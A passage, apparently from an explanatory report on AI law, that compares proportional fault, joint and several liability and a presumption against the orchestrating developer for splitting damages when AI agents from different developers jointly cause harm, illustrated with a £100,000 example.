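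Srinivasan (2026) sets out three ways for legislators to do this when agents from different developers act together. Suppose a court puts 50% of the blame on the furniture maker, 30% on the supplier and 20% on the developer:

- With proportional fault, the supplier pays £60,000 and the developer pays £40,000. If the developer is bankrupt, the furniture maker loses its £40,000.
- With joint and several liability, the furniture maker can collect the full £100,000 from either company, which must then recover the other's share. The EU's directive uses this rule when several companies are liable for the same damage.
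- With a presumption against the developer of the orchestrating agent, that developer bears the main responsibility unless it can show otherwise. This wouldn't help here, because neither agent was directing the other.

Joint and several liability is the best of these rules for an innocent outsider, who shouldn't have to work out which agent made the decisive mistake. It also gives companies a reason to choose partners that keep good logs and can pay their share. Proportional fault is fairer between businesses that both chose to use agents. No rule for dividing blame helps when nobody can trace the harm to any company, or when it results from thousands of agents each behaving reasonably.
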